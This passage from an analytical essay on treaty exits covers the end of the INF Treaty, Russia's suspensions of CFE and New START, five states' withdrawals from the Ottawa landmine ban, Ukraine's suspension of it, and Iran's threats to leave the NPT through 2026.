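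Russia first denied that any such missile existed. After Washington published the missile's name, Russia acknowledged it but denied that it had the alleged range. Sergey Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said in November 2018 that the 9M729 was an improved missile for the Iskander launcher, and that its longest flight, in September 2017, had covered less than 480 kilometers. This did not answer the charge, because the long flights that Coats described had taken place earlier and from a fixed launcher. Coats complained that Russia had refused to answer any questions about those flights.

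The United States gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved but published only its conclusions, so the public could not check the evidence. The Dutch government told its parliament in November 2018 that it could confirm the missile from its own sources, and all the NATO allies endorsed the American finding that December. Better evidence came after the treaty ended. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister confirmed that Russia had fired the 9M729 at his country. Another senior Ukrainian official told Reuters that Russia had done so 23 times since August, and a military source said that one missile had flown more than 1,200 kilometers. Ukraine is not a neutral source, and Russia might have extended the missile's range after 2019, but the reports fit Coats's account far better than Ryabkov's.

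The Diplomat (2018) reported that Russia in turn claimed that American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, that the target missiles used in American missile defense tests had forbidden ranges, and that the Mk 41 launchers at a missile defense base in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Washington answered that drones, unlike cruise missiles, return from their missions, that the treaty allowed the targets, and that the Romanian launchers had held only interceptors. The complaint about the launchers had the most substance, because warships fire Tomahawks from the Mk 41 and Russia had no right to inspect the Romanian base to see how the version there differed.

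### The ultimatum and the notice

In December 2017 the Trump administration reaffirmed its support for the treaty and began research on its own missile, within the treaty's limits. On 20 October 2018 Trump unexpectedly announced that the United States would leave. On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply, reportedly after Germany and other allies had asked for more time. The United States promised not to test, produce or deploy banned missiles in the meantime.

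The two governments met in Geneva on 15 January 2019. According to press reports, Russia offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not reach a forbidden range if the United States demonstrated that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment. Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state for arms control, argued that inspecting a missile would not establish how far it could fly. Russia nevertheless showed the missile's canister to foreign officers and journalists on 23 January and said that the extra length held a larger warhead. American and NATO officials stayed away.

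Thompson was right that a parked canister proves little. Examining the fuel tank and engine would have proved more, and by refusing the exchange the United States also avoided scrutiny of its own launchers. But Russia had denied any violation for more than five years, and a display ten days before the deadline looked like an attempt to gain time.

On 2 February 2019 the United States immediately suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty, relying on the rule that one side's material breach entitles the other to stop performing. Separately, it gave six months' notice of withdrawal under the treaty's supreme-interest clause, citing Russia's violation as the extraordinary event. It had given sixty days' warning of the suspension, less than the three months the Vienna Convention normally requires, but it is not a party to the Convention and had been complaining about the violation since 2013.

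Russia could contest the claim of a material breach, but the self-judging withdrawal clause did not require the United States to prove it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* notes that the president could invoke the clause without consulting Congress. Congress had already said in a 2018 law that it considered Russia's conduct a material breach and believed the United States was entitled to suspend the treaty. A few Democratic senators introduced a bill to withhold money for new missiles until the administration had, among other things, named an ally willing to host them.

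Pompeo said that the United States would reconsider if Russia returned to compliance within the six-month notice period, according to The Moscow Times (2019). Putin answered the American suspension with a Russian one on the same day. NATO's defense ministers again urged Russia to comply in June, but neither side changed its position, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

### Sixteen days

On 18 August 2019, the United States fired a ground-launched cruise missile from San Nicolas Island, off California, that flew more than 500 kilometers. The INF Treaty, which had ended 16 days earlier, would have prohibited the test. Most of the hardware already existed. The missile was a version of the Tomahawk, which the Navy had used since the 1980s and which the treaty had eliminated in its ground-launched form. The launcher was a Mk 41 mounted on a trailer.

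The notice period hardly slowed this work because the United States suspended its obligations on the day it gave notice. In March 2019 the Pentagon announced that it would start making components, which it said would have been inconsistent with the treaty before 2 February. Officials told reporters that they planned a first flight in August. If the United States had given notice without suspending, it could have done design work during the six months but could not have made missile stages or launchers, and the test would probably have come months later. Russia received an accurate warning, but the American program did not pause during the notice period.

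The short interval between the treaty's end and the US test understates breakout time. The test came twenty months after the decision to begin research, and the Army did not receive its first battery of Typhon, a truck-mounted launcher for Tomahawks and SM-6 missiles, until the end of 2022. It first sent one abroad in April 2024, 56 months after the treaty ended. Russia had violated the treaty and already had its battalions in the field when Pompeo issued his ultimatum, so it was years ahead of the United States, which followed the treaty's withdrawal rules.

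That helps explain why Russia itself never used the exit clause. Russian officials had complained openly about the treaty in 2005 and 2007 and hinted at leaving. Withdrawal would have freed the United States to build the same missiles and alarmed Europe. Coats thought Russia wanted to keep the United States constrained while Russia "quietly built and deployed" its own force. Even when a treaty is easy to leave, a party can be tempted to cheat if it values the other side's compliance more than its own freedom.

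The test also weakened the American answer to Russia's complaint about the base in Romania. Under the treaty, once a party had tested a type of launcher with a banned missile, every launcher of that type was banned. Until August 2019, Washington could truthfully say that nobody had fired a cruise missile from a Mk 41 on land. Putin cited the test as proof that the base in Romania would need only new software to fire cruise missiles. The Pentagon replied that the trailer-mounted launcher used in the test was not the same as the one in Romania.

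### China's missiles

In October 2018, Trump gave two reasons for leaving the treaty, Russia's violation of it and China's absence from it. China had built a large force of land-based missiles of the range that the treaty barred the United States and Russia from having. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 percent of China's missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a party. Russia shared this concern, and in October 2007 Moscow and Washington jointly invited other countries to accept the ban, but none did.

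Some evidence suggests that China mattered more than the Russian violation. Defense Secretary James Mattis had said in 2017 that the violation would not give Moscow a "significant military advantage". The day after the treaty ended, his successor, Mark Esper, said he wanted to place new missiles in Asia, preferably within months. The first Typhon battery sent abroad went to the Philippines. On the other hand, the Obama administration had spent years dealing with the violation without seeking to leave the treaty, and Pompeo's offer to reconsider would not have affected China's missiles even if Russia had accepted it.

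Russia's violation was probably real and serious enough to justify leaving. China made leaving more attractive than the alternatives, such as suspending the treaty indefinitely or bargaining over inspections. China's missiles were clearly related to the treaty's subject matter, so they could have provided legal grounds for withdrawal, but not for suspension, because China was not a party and could not breach the treaty. They also would not have won the allies over so easily. In a statement on the day the treaty ended, quoted by the U.S. Department of War, NATO blamed Russia and described the notice period as a "final opportunity" for it to comply.

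### The moratorium and the new missiles

When he suspended the treaty in February 2019, Putin promised that Russia would not station missiles of the banned range in any region until American ones appeared there. He later invited NATO to join the moratorium. In October 2020 he offered to keep the 9M729 out of European Russia and to accept mutual inspections, including at the base in Romania. NATO declined because, by its account, Russia had already deployed a missile that the moratorium was supposed to keep out.

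Russia ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025. Its foreign ministry said the conditions for it had disappeared and pointed to American launchers in the Philippines, Australia and Denmark. The moratorium had never restrained Russia much. In November 2024 Russia had fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. According to the Pentagon, it was based on the RS-26, which Russia had tested while the treaty was in force and counted as an intercontinental missile.

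| Missile or launcher | Country | Where it has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Typhon (Army launcher for Tomahawk and SM-6) | United States | Philippines since April 2024; Japan and Australia for exercises in 2025 |
| Mk 70 (Navy launcher in a shipping container) | United States | Danish island of Bornholm for several exercises; Norway in August 2026 |
| Dark Eagle (hypersonic missile) | United States | Australia for an exercise in 2025 |
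| 9M729 (cruise missile) | Russia | Several bases in Russia; fired at Ukraine |
| Oreshnik (ballistic missile) | Russia | Fired at Ukraine from November 2024; Belarus from December 2025 |

Washington and Berlin announced in July 2024 that American missiles of this kind would be stationed in Germany from 2026. But in September 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant counted only two European countries, Denmark and Norway, to which the United States had brought its new launchers. The launcher in Norway came to Trondheim for an exercise from 26 August to 4 September. According to News' *Moscow warns US missile deployment in Norway could be targeted* (2026), American public materials do not specify which missiles, if any, came with it.

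Russia reacted as if the deployment were permanent. Its foreign ministry said that a Tomahawk fired from there could reach Moscow and that Russia's strategic forces were including the sites among their targets. It added that such steps had "reset to zero" the conditions for talks on strategic weapons (Reuters' *Russia slams US dispatch of missile system to Norway* (2026)). The ministry did not mention the 9M729, which can reach most of NATO Europe if the American and Ukrainian accounts of its range are right.

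### Suspending instead of leaving

The INF suspensions lasted only six months because they ran alongside a notice of withdrawal. Russia has also suspended two treaties without giving notice of withdrawal at the time, and for much longer. Besides the grounds of breach and changed circumstances, the Vienna Convention allows a state to suspend a treaty if the treaty provides for it or all the parties agree. A state that suspends a treaty should not obstruct its return to operation. Neither of the treaties that Russia suspended this way has an article on suspension, which is a ground for objecting to the suspensions. Ukraine faced a similar objection when it suspended the landmine ban in 2025.

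The first treaty Russia suspended was the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty). It capped the tanks, armored vehicles, heavy artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO countries and the Soviet bloc could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. Its supreme-interest clause required 150 days' notice of withdrawal. The collapse of the Soviet bloc made the treaty's limits obsolete, and in 1999 the parties signed a revised version with limits for each country. NATO members refused to ratify this version until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova.

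In July 2007 Putin announced that Russia would suspend the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe because of "extraordinary circumstances", which included NATO's enlargement and the failure to ratify the treaty's new version. The suspension took effect 150 days later, on 12 December. Russia took both the phrase and the notice period from the treaty's withdrawal clause, but it formally remained a party. It stopped reporting its forces and receiving inspectors, though its diplomats attended the treaty's consultative group until March 2015.

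The other parties had no good response, because withdrawing would have meant losing the limits and inspections that still bound everyone else. They kept sending Russia their data for almost four years, until November 2011, and continued to observe the treaty among themselves. Russia was still a party when it annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. It gave formal notice of withdrawal in June 2023 and left on 7 November, nearly 16 years after the suspension began. The United States and its NATO allies then suspended the treaty themselves.

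New START, the second treaty, was more important. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries exchanged data on their forces twice a year, notified each other of movements and could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States wanted to resume them in 2022, Russia refused, and in January 2023 the State Department found that Russia was violating the treaty.

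On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), he said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. The foreign ministry added an older complaint that the United States had removed converted bombers and submarine launch tubes from the count in a way Russia could not verify. Washington called the suspension legally invalid and argued that Russia was still bound by the treaty and was violating it. In its view, the United States could therefore lawfully withhold its own data, notifications and inspections in return, and by June it had done so.

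Russia promised to respect the numerical limits until the treaty expired and to keep announcing its long-range missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States also said it would stay within the limits. Each now had to estimate the other's warheads without inspectors, who had been able to look under a missile's nose cone and count them. In January 2025 the State Department told the Senate that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but had made no large increase. The limits therefore held approximately for three years without the treaty's verification measures. The two countries probably could not have relied on this much longer, because satellites can count silos and submarines but not the warheads on each missile.

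Suspension suited Russia better than withdrawal. Under Article XIV of New START, Russia would have had to give three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events behind its decision. The United States would then have been free to load more of its many stored warheads onto missiles that had room for them. By suspending, Russia ended the inspections within days while the American force stayed the same size. It could also have resumed the treaty without a new vote in the American Senate. The United States stopped supplying information too, but this hurt Russia less than losing Russian information hurt the United States, because the American government publishes far more about its nuclear forces.

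In one respect, suspension is worse for the other parties than an open exit, because a state can suspend without warning and without citing an event. It also leaves them unsure whether to treat the suspending state as a violator or as a party that may come back. The CFE parties did some of each.

### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its text allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia had already used in 2021. For the first time in more than half a century, no agreement limited the two largest nuclear arsenals. Neither government had to give the notice and justification that the exit clause required for withdrawal.

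Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump never formally accepted. He called the treaty a "bad deal" and wanted a new one that included China. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026 and going forward" (Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026)). Russia answered that Britain and France should also be included. Axios reported that the negotiators had discussed observing the limits informally for six months, but the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that any extension would have to be formal. The two sides agreed to restore contacts between their senior military officers, which had been cut off since 2021.

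The quick talks that Peskov predicted in February did not take place. In August, half a year after the expiry, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. Ryabkov repeated on 16 September that a dialogue on strategic weapons "does not exist" (Sputnik's *Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Says No Dialogue With US on Strategic Stability* (2026)).

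Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but not to limit their own arsenals. China has more than 600 warheads, and the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each. China still insists that the other two make deep cuts first, Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

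The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China start by agreeing to announce missile launches in advance. The United States and Russia still follow their existing agreement to do so, and China has one with Russia. The more ambitious proposal is for all three to stay voluntarily below New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach even if it fills all its launchers. China has rejected calls for new agreements on launch notices, though it warned the United States before its missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

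## Five states leave the landmine ban, 2025–2026

Five countries that border Russia and were at peace left the 1997 Ottawa Convention between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine suspended the convention in 2025 but could not leave it, because a departing state stays bound for as long as it is at war. Russia has suspended other treaties, although it was free to leave them.

The convention bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. Parties may not use, make, store or transfer these mines, and they must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten. The convention entered into force in March 1999. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The treaty's main achievement is that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026)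 takes these figures from the latest Landmine Monitor, an annual report by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Five states have left and Lebanon recently joined, so the treaty now has 162 parties.

### What Article 20 requires

Article 20 of the Ottawa Convention, quoted in Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention*, lets each party withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty". The NPT uses the same phrase, but Article 20 does not mention extraordinary events or supreme interests. The departing state must notify the other parties, the UN Secretary-General as depositary and the Security Council, and include "a full explanation of the reasons". The article sets no standard for those reasons, so other parties cannot argue that they fall short of it, as Bunn and Timerbaev argued about North Korea's. Human Rights Watch, which campaigned against the five exits,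 called them harmful "albeit lawful" in *States should protect civilians* (2025).

The withdrawal takes effect six months after the depositary receives the notice. If the state is "engaged in an armed conflict" on that day, it remains bound until the conflict ends. Because the test applies at the end of the six months, a state that gave notice in peacetime and was attacked in the fifth month would have to fight without mines. The rule applies equally to a state that started the war and one that was invaded.

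Article 20 follows the 1949 Geneva Conventions, under which a state that renounces them during a war remains bound until peace has been concluded and the prisoners have gone home. Rules for war would be of little use if a government could cancel them once the fighting began. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions has the same restriction on wartime withdrawal as the landmine ban.

The nuclear prohibition treaty of 2017 also bars exit in wartime, but combines this bar with a supreme-interest clause. A government may decide for itself that its supreme interests are in danger, yet it must stay in the treaty if the danger has already become a war. No state has tried to leave it. The Washington Naval Treaty, by contrast, let a party at war suspend most of its obligations.

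### The votes and the dates

On 18 March 2025 the defense ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the landmine ban. They wrote that military threats to the NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased", and promised to keep protecting civilians in wartime, according to TRT World's *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty*. Finland announced on 1 April that it would leave too.

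| State | Vote in parliament, 2025 | Notice received | Exit took effect | Plans for mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 16 April, 66 to 14 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Said in March 2025 that it could produce them |
| Lithuania | 8 May, 107 to 0 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Plans to produce them |
| Estonia | 4 June, 81 to 1 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Said in March 2025 that it had no plans to use them |
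| Finland | 19 June, 157 to 18 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | One million, with production from 2028 |
| Poland | 25 June, 413 to 15 (lower house) | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Almost 15 million, with production possibly from late 2026 |

The governments gave similar reasons but had different needs. Lithuania's parliamentary speaker, Saulius Skvernelis, cited his country's long border with unfriendly states and said that the enemy "is not bound by any conventions". Latvia wanted the option of producing mines and left the military to decide on their use. Estonia's defense minister, Hanno Pevkur, stressed that his country stood with its allies. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said that his country faced no immediate military threat but that Russia was a long-term danger to Europe. Under a supreme-interest clause, Finland would have had to claim that an event had already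 jeopardized its supreme interests.

Poland has gone furthest since leaving. It intends to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, and Polish officials have raised the prospect of laying them along the border and exporting them to allies, according to Landmine Monitor 2026, as reported in The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Production could start as early as the end of 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*. The planned purchase is about 14 times the stockpile of just over one million mines that Poland destroyed under the treaty. Finland's planned million would roughly replace what it destroyed. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) also lists Lithuania among the states with production plans. No report has emerged that any of the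 five has laid mines since leaving.

Landmines are simple enough to produce quickly, and these governments could have moved much faster if they had wanted to. But Finland expects its first new mines about two years after its exit, so it would have gained nothing by waiting to leave until a war looked likely.

### Why they left together

Twelve days before the joint recommendation, Lithuania had become the first country to leave the ban on cluster munitions. Amnesty International called this "disastrous", and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned that it weakened protection for civilians. No government imposed any penalty. Lithuania had shown that a NATO member could leave a humanitarian treaty and face only a few weeks of criticism, and four or five states leaving together could expect to share that criticism.

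They also had a military reason to coordinate. The Baltic states and Poland plan their defense jointly within NATO, and an attacker could look for the stretch of border with the weakest obstacles. Estonia had no plans for mines of its own, but if it had stayed in the treaty, its soldiers could not have helped allies lay them, even on Estonian soil.

Japan in 1934 and the United States in 2001 each asked rivals to join them in ending a treaty, and the rivals refused because they wanted the limits to continue. The five states leaving the landmine ban were allies facing a common enemy, Russia, which had never joined the treaty. None of them needed to fear that leaving would free Russia to lay mines, because Russia was already laying them. Leaving together also did not make any of them less safe from the others.

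Many critics objected to the withdrawals, but they had little leverage. By December 2025, at least 22 parties, the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC and more than 100 Nobel laureates had expressed concern, and at least 80,000 Europeans had signed a petition, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Most of the treaty's then 166 parties had not spoken up. Delegates at the parties' annual meeting in Geneva that month widely expressed "regret", as Donmez (2025) reported in *Global Mine Ban Treaty Meeting Ends with Withdrawals by Five States*. Many of the treaty's strongest supporters are NATO or European Union members, and they were unlikely to punish allies for preparing to defend a border they had themselves promised to defend.

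Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty and publicly regretted Finland's decision. Its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometers long, compared with Finland's 1,340, but its choice shows that the threat from Russia was not enough by itself to make a state leave.

Leaving did complicate cooperation within the alliance. The convention forbids its parties to assist anyone in a banned activity, and Sweden, which is still a party, reads this rule strictly. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study by the Swedish defense research agency FOI, predicts that this will be a particular challenge for Finland and Sweden because their armed forces work so closely together. It recommends that the allies quickly find ways to reconcile military needs with their legal duties. Swedish troops in Finland could not help lay a Finnish minefield, for example, and their commanders would need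 rules on operating behind one.

### The military argument and the civilian cost

Defenders of the exits argue that mines let a small army hold a long front. A minefield slows attackers while artillery and drones find them, and a mine costs far less than the soldier who would otherwise watch that ground. The convention permits anti-tank mines, but attackers on foot can walk past them or lift them by hand unless anti-personnel mines are mixed in. This matters more because Russia has often attacked with small groups of infantry in Ukraine. According to FOI, new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics, drawn from the war in Ukraine, did the most to change Finland's position. Finland's demography and economy, and political shifts at home and in the United States, also contributed.

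The best battlefield evidence for mines is Ukraine's counteroffensive of summer 2023, which stalled partly in deep Russian minefields. The Russians had laid anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together, so it is unclear how much the anti-personnel mines, the kind the treaty bans, contributed. An ICRC study published in 1996 reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines played a major part in the outcome, a result that helped the campaign for the ban. But anti-personnel mines may save a defender soldiers and time without deciding a war, and the study predates the drones that now watch minefields.

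Opponents of withdrawal argue mainly that mines harm civilians. Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 84 percent of them civilians. Mines also go on killing after the fighting that justified them has ended. Casualties in Syria rose by more than half, to 1,602, as people returned home after the fall of the Assad government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). In February 2026, the Ukrainian government's mine action platform estimated that about 132,000 square kilometers of the country, roughly the area of Greece, may be contaminated.

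Finns and Poles would be the people most at risk from Finnish or Polish minefields in a future war. The Loop's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?* argues from this that the governments left the treaty mainly to signal that they would "do whatever it takes", because accepting harm to one's own population shows resolve. This explanation fits Estonia, which left without planning to use mines, better than Poland, which is buying millions of them. Overton (2026), in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, warns that Finland's purchase would endanger civilians and erode the protections the treaty built up.

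Departing governments can address some of this by mapping and fencing their minefields, or by keeping the mines in depots until an attack is imminent. A regular army defending prepared positions is more likely to record where it puts mines than the militias and soldiers fighting in Myanmar, which had the most mine casualties of any country in 2025. These precautions work less well once the front moves and soldiers lay mines in haste or drop them from drones, as Ukraine now does.

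### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine ratified the convention in 2005, when few people expected Russia to invade. On 29 June 2025 a Ukrainian lawmaker, Roman Kostenko, announced that President Zelensky had signed a decree to withdraw. "We cannot remain tied down in conditions where the enemy has no restrictions," he said, as quoted in TRT World's *Zelenskyy signs decree to exit Ukraine from anti-landmine treaty*. Under Article 20, however, a withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war ended. In July Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the convention until then.

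Like Russia's suspensions, Ukraine's had no basis in the treaty, so Ukraine relied on the Vienna Convention. Russia could not have breached the mine ban because it was not a party, so the ground that best fits Ukraine's complaint is a fundamental change of circumstances. A neighbor's full-scale invasion is certainly a change, but it is hard to call it unforeseen, because the mine ban's negotiators had written a clause for parties at war.

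The International Campaign to Ban Landmines gave the parties three objections to suspension. Article 1 prohibits the use of mines "under any circumstances". The ban on leaving during a war shows that the negotiators wanted the obligations to apply in wartime. And a suspension could amount to a reservation (a state's declaration that part of a treaty does not apply to it), which the convention forbids. The second objection is the most persuasive, because it would make little sense to bar a state at war from withdrawing with six months' notice but let it suspend its obligations at once.

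Ukraine also argued from self-defense. In April 2026 the foreign ministry's spokesman, Heorhii Tykhyi, invoked Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves every state's right to defend itself, and cited the killings in Bucha, Izium and Mariupol. He said the issue was protecting Ukrainians "here and now" rather than reciprocity, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. He added that security in the region had changed so fundamentally that the Baltic states, Poland and Finland had taken similar steps.

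Tykhyi's appeal to the neighbors helps him politically but not legally, since they left by the procedure in Article 20. His self-defense argument is stronger. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts rules of international law, proposed in 2011 that a state defending itself may suspend a treaty that is incompatible with its right of self-defense. But the same proposals say that a treaty's own provisions on armed conflict apply, and the commission's commentary excludes treaties designed for wartime. A state acting in self-defense must still follow the rules on which weapons it may use.

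Several governments sent the UN Secretary-General formal objections to Ukraine's suspension. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* names Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia, and Responsible Statecraft adds Australia, France, Ireland and the United Kingdom as countries that objected or otherwise signaled opposition. Responsible Statecraft argues that under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention these messages should prevent the suspension from being valid. As a party to that convention, Ukraine was obliged by the objections to seek a peaceful settlement, but they did not stop it from using mines.

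After difficult negotiations, the parties agreed on a common position at their Geneva meeting of 1 to 5 December 2025. In their final report, they stated that "the Convention does not allow the suspension of its operation and consequently its obligations", confirmed that Ukraine was still bound, and called on it to keep working within the convention. Such a statement carries weight in interpreting the treaty, but the meeting set no penalty, and no court has ruled on Ukraine's suspension.

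### How far the wartime bar held

Article 20 was written to prevent a state from leaving the convention during a war, when it most wants landmines. Ukraine is the first party to test this bar by trying to leave. The bar held legally, because the other parties did not accept Ukraine's suspension, and Ukraine will owe the convention's full obligations when the war ends without having to rejoin.

The bar did not keep Ukraine from using mines. Landmine Monitor 2026 found that Ukraine was using and producing them, including 3D-printed mines and mines dropped from drones. Its compliance had been doubtful even before the suspension. Human Rights Watch had reported that Ukrainian rockets scattered anti-personnel mines around Izium in 2022, when Russian troops held the city. In November 2024 the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with such mines. Ukraine had also never finished destroying the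 stockpile it inherited from the Soviet Union, though its deadline was 2010.

It is hard to say how much the treaty hurt Ukraine on the battlefield. For more than three years its government formally accepted a ban that Russia had never joined, and it could not legally build up production or ask allies for mines. Without the bar on withdrawing during a war, Ukraine could have given notice on the day of the invasion, 24 February 2022, and left lawfully six months later. Nobody has shown that more mines would have saved much territory, but they could have spared soldiers at a time when Ukraine is short of infantry.

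The diplomatic consequences have been modest. Ukraine has faced formal objections, including from governments that arm it, and the Monitor now calls it a violator, but it still received 28 percent of global mine action funding in 2025. Its partners had good reasons to continue funding it, since Russia caused most of the contamination and Ukrainian civilians would suffer if clearance stopped.

Norwegian People's Aid warned that accepting the suspension would have opened a "back door" out of treaties meant for wartime. Responsible Statecraft saw a similar danger to the Geneva Conventions and the bans on chemical and biological weapons. Because the parties rejected the suspension, later governments cannot cite it as a lawful precedent, but they can still point to a state that ignored the ruling and kept its allies' support.

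The bar also gives a threatened state a reason to leave early. Finland and Poland could withdraw only because nobody had yet attacked them. A supreme-interest clause, at least in principle, makes a state wait until the danger arises, but under Article 20 a state that waits until it is certain of the danger may be too late to leave. The five governments would probably have left anyway after watching the war in Ukraine, but the bar made it risky for them to put off the decision for a few more years while they were still at peace.

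## Iran threatens to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 2025–2026

Iran has debated leaving the NPT during a conflict, whereas the five states that left the landmine ban did so in peacetime. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked again from 28 February 2026. The NPT has no wartime bar on withdrawal like the landmine ban's, so Iran could give notice on any day. By the end of November 2026 it had not done so, but it was keeping inspectors out of nearly all its nuclear facilities and its officials were still raising the possibility of withdrawal.

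### Censure and bombing, June 2025

Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent, most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and weapons designers want about 90 percent. Under a 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers, Iran accepted a limit of 3.67 percent in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran exceeded the limit the next year. In February 2021 Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and which Iran had signed but never ratified. By 2025 it was enriching to 60 percent.

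On 31 May 2025 the IAEA reported on four sites where Iran had done undeclared nuclear work, and tied three of them to an old, organized secret program. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the report showed clearly that Iran had violated its safeguards obligations but contained no evidence of a current illicit program. On 12 June the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance, according to the association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June.

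Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later. By the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

On 2 July President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, answered that Iran could not suspend safeguards under any circumstances. In September he and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting the bombed sites. When the IAEA's board passed another resolution on 20 November, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated (Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). By February 2026 Iran was telling the agency that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to the IAEA's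 *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

### War and referral, 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, with Grossi present to advise on verification. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The first strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. On 8 March the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Leader, elected his son Mojtaba. Later strikes damaged the entrance to the main enrichment plant at Natanz and a structure about 350 meters from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power plant.

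In late March, members of parliament filed a fast-track bill to leave the NPT. Foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei said the government was reviewing withdrawal and asked what benefit there was in a treaty whose "bullying parties" attacked Iran's nuclear facilities (quoted in FDD, *Iran Revives Threat to Withdraw From Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 2026).

A settlement looked possible in mid-June, when Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum on ending the war. The final agreement was to settle what would happen to Iran's enriched uranium. One option was to dilute it inside the country under IAEA supervision. On 8 July the United States struck Iran again, citing an attack on a merchant ship in the Strait of Hormuz, and Trump declared the ceasefire over.

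The IAEA's board had found Iran in non-compliance again in June. On 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The board had last reported Iran to the Council in 2006, when the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judges a similar response unlikely this time, because Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis".

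Calls for withdrawal grew in Tehran. That month 130 lawmakers signed a statement asking parliament to begin the legal process "in the shortest possible time". On 20 September Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported that a bill had reached the board that sets parliament's agenda. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts said it was unavoidably necessary to examine withdrawal, revise the country's defense doctrine and establish deterrence. Until then the idea had circulated mostly in parliament, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026).

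Baghaei said on 23 November that Iran had taken no decision on leaving the treaty. The Bulgarian news site Fakti also quotes him as saying that the ministry had not been informed of any decision to leave and that Iran still considered itself bound by the treaty. Trend's *Iran says locations linked to aggression will become legitimate targets* reports that he warned at another press conference on 30 November that Iran would treat any place used to attack it as a legitimate target. No report of a withdrawal notice had appeared by then.

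### Who can decide

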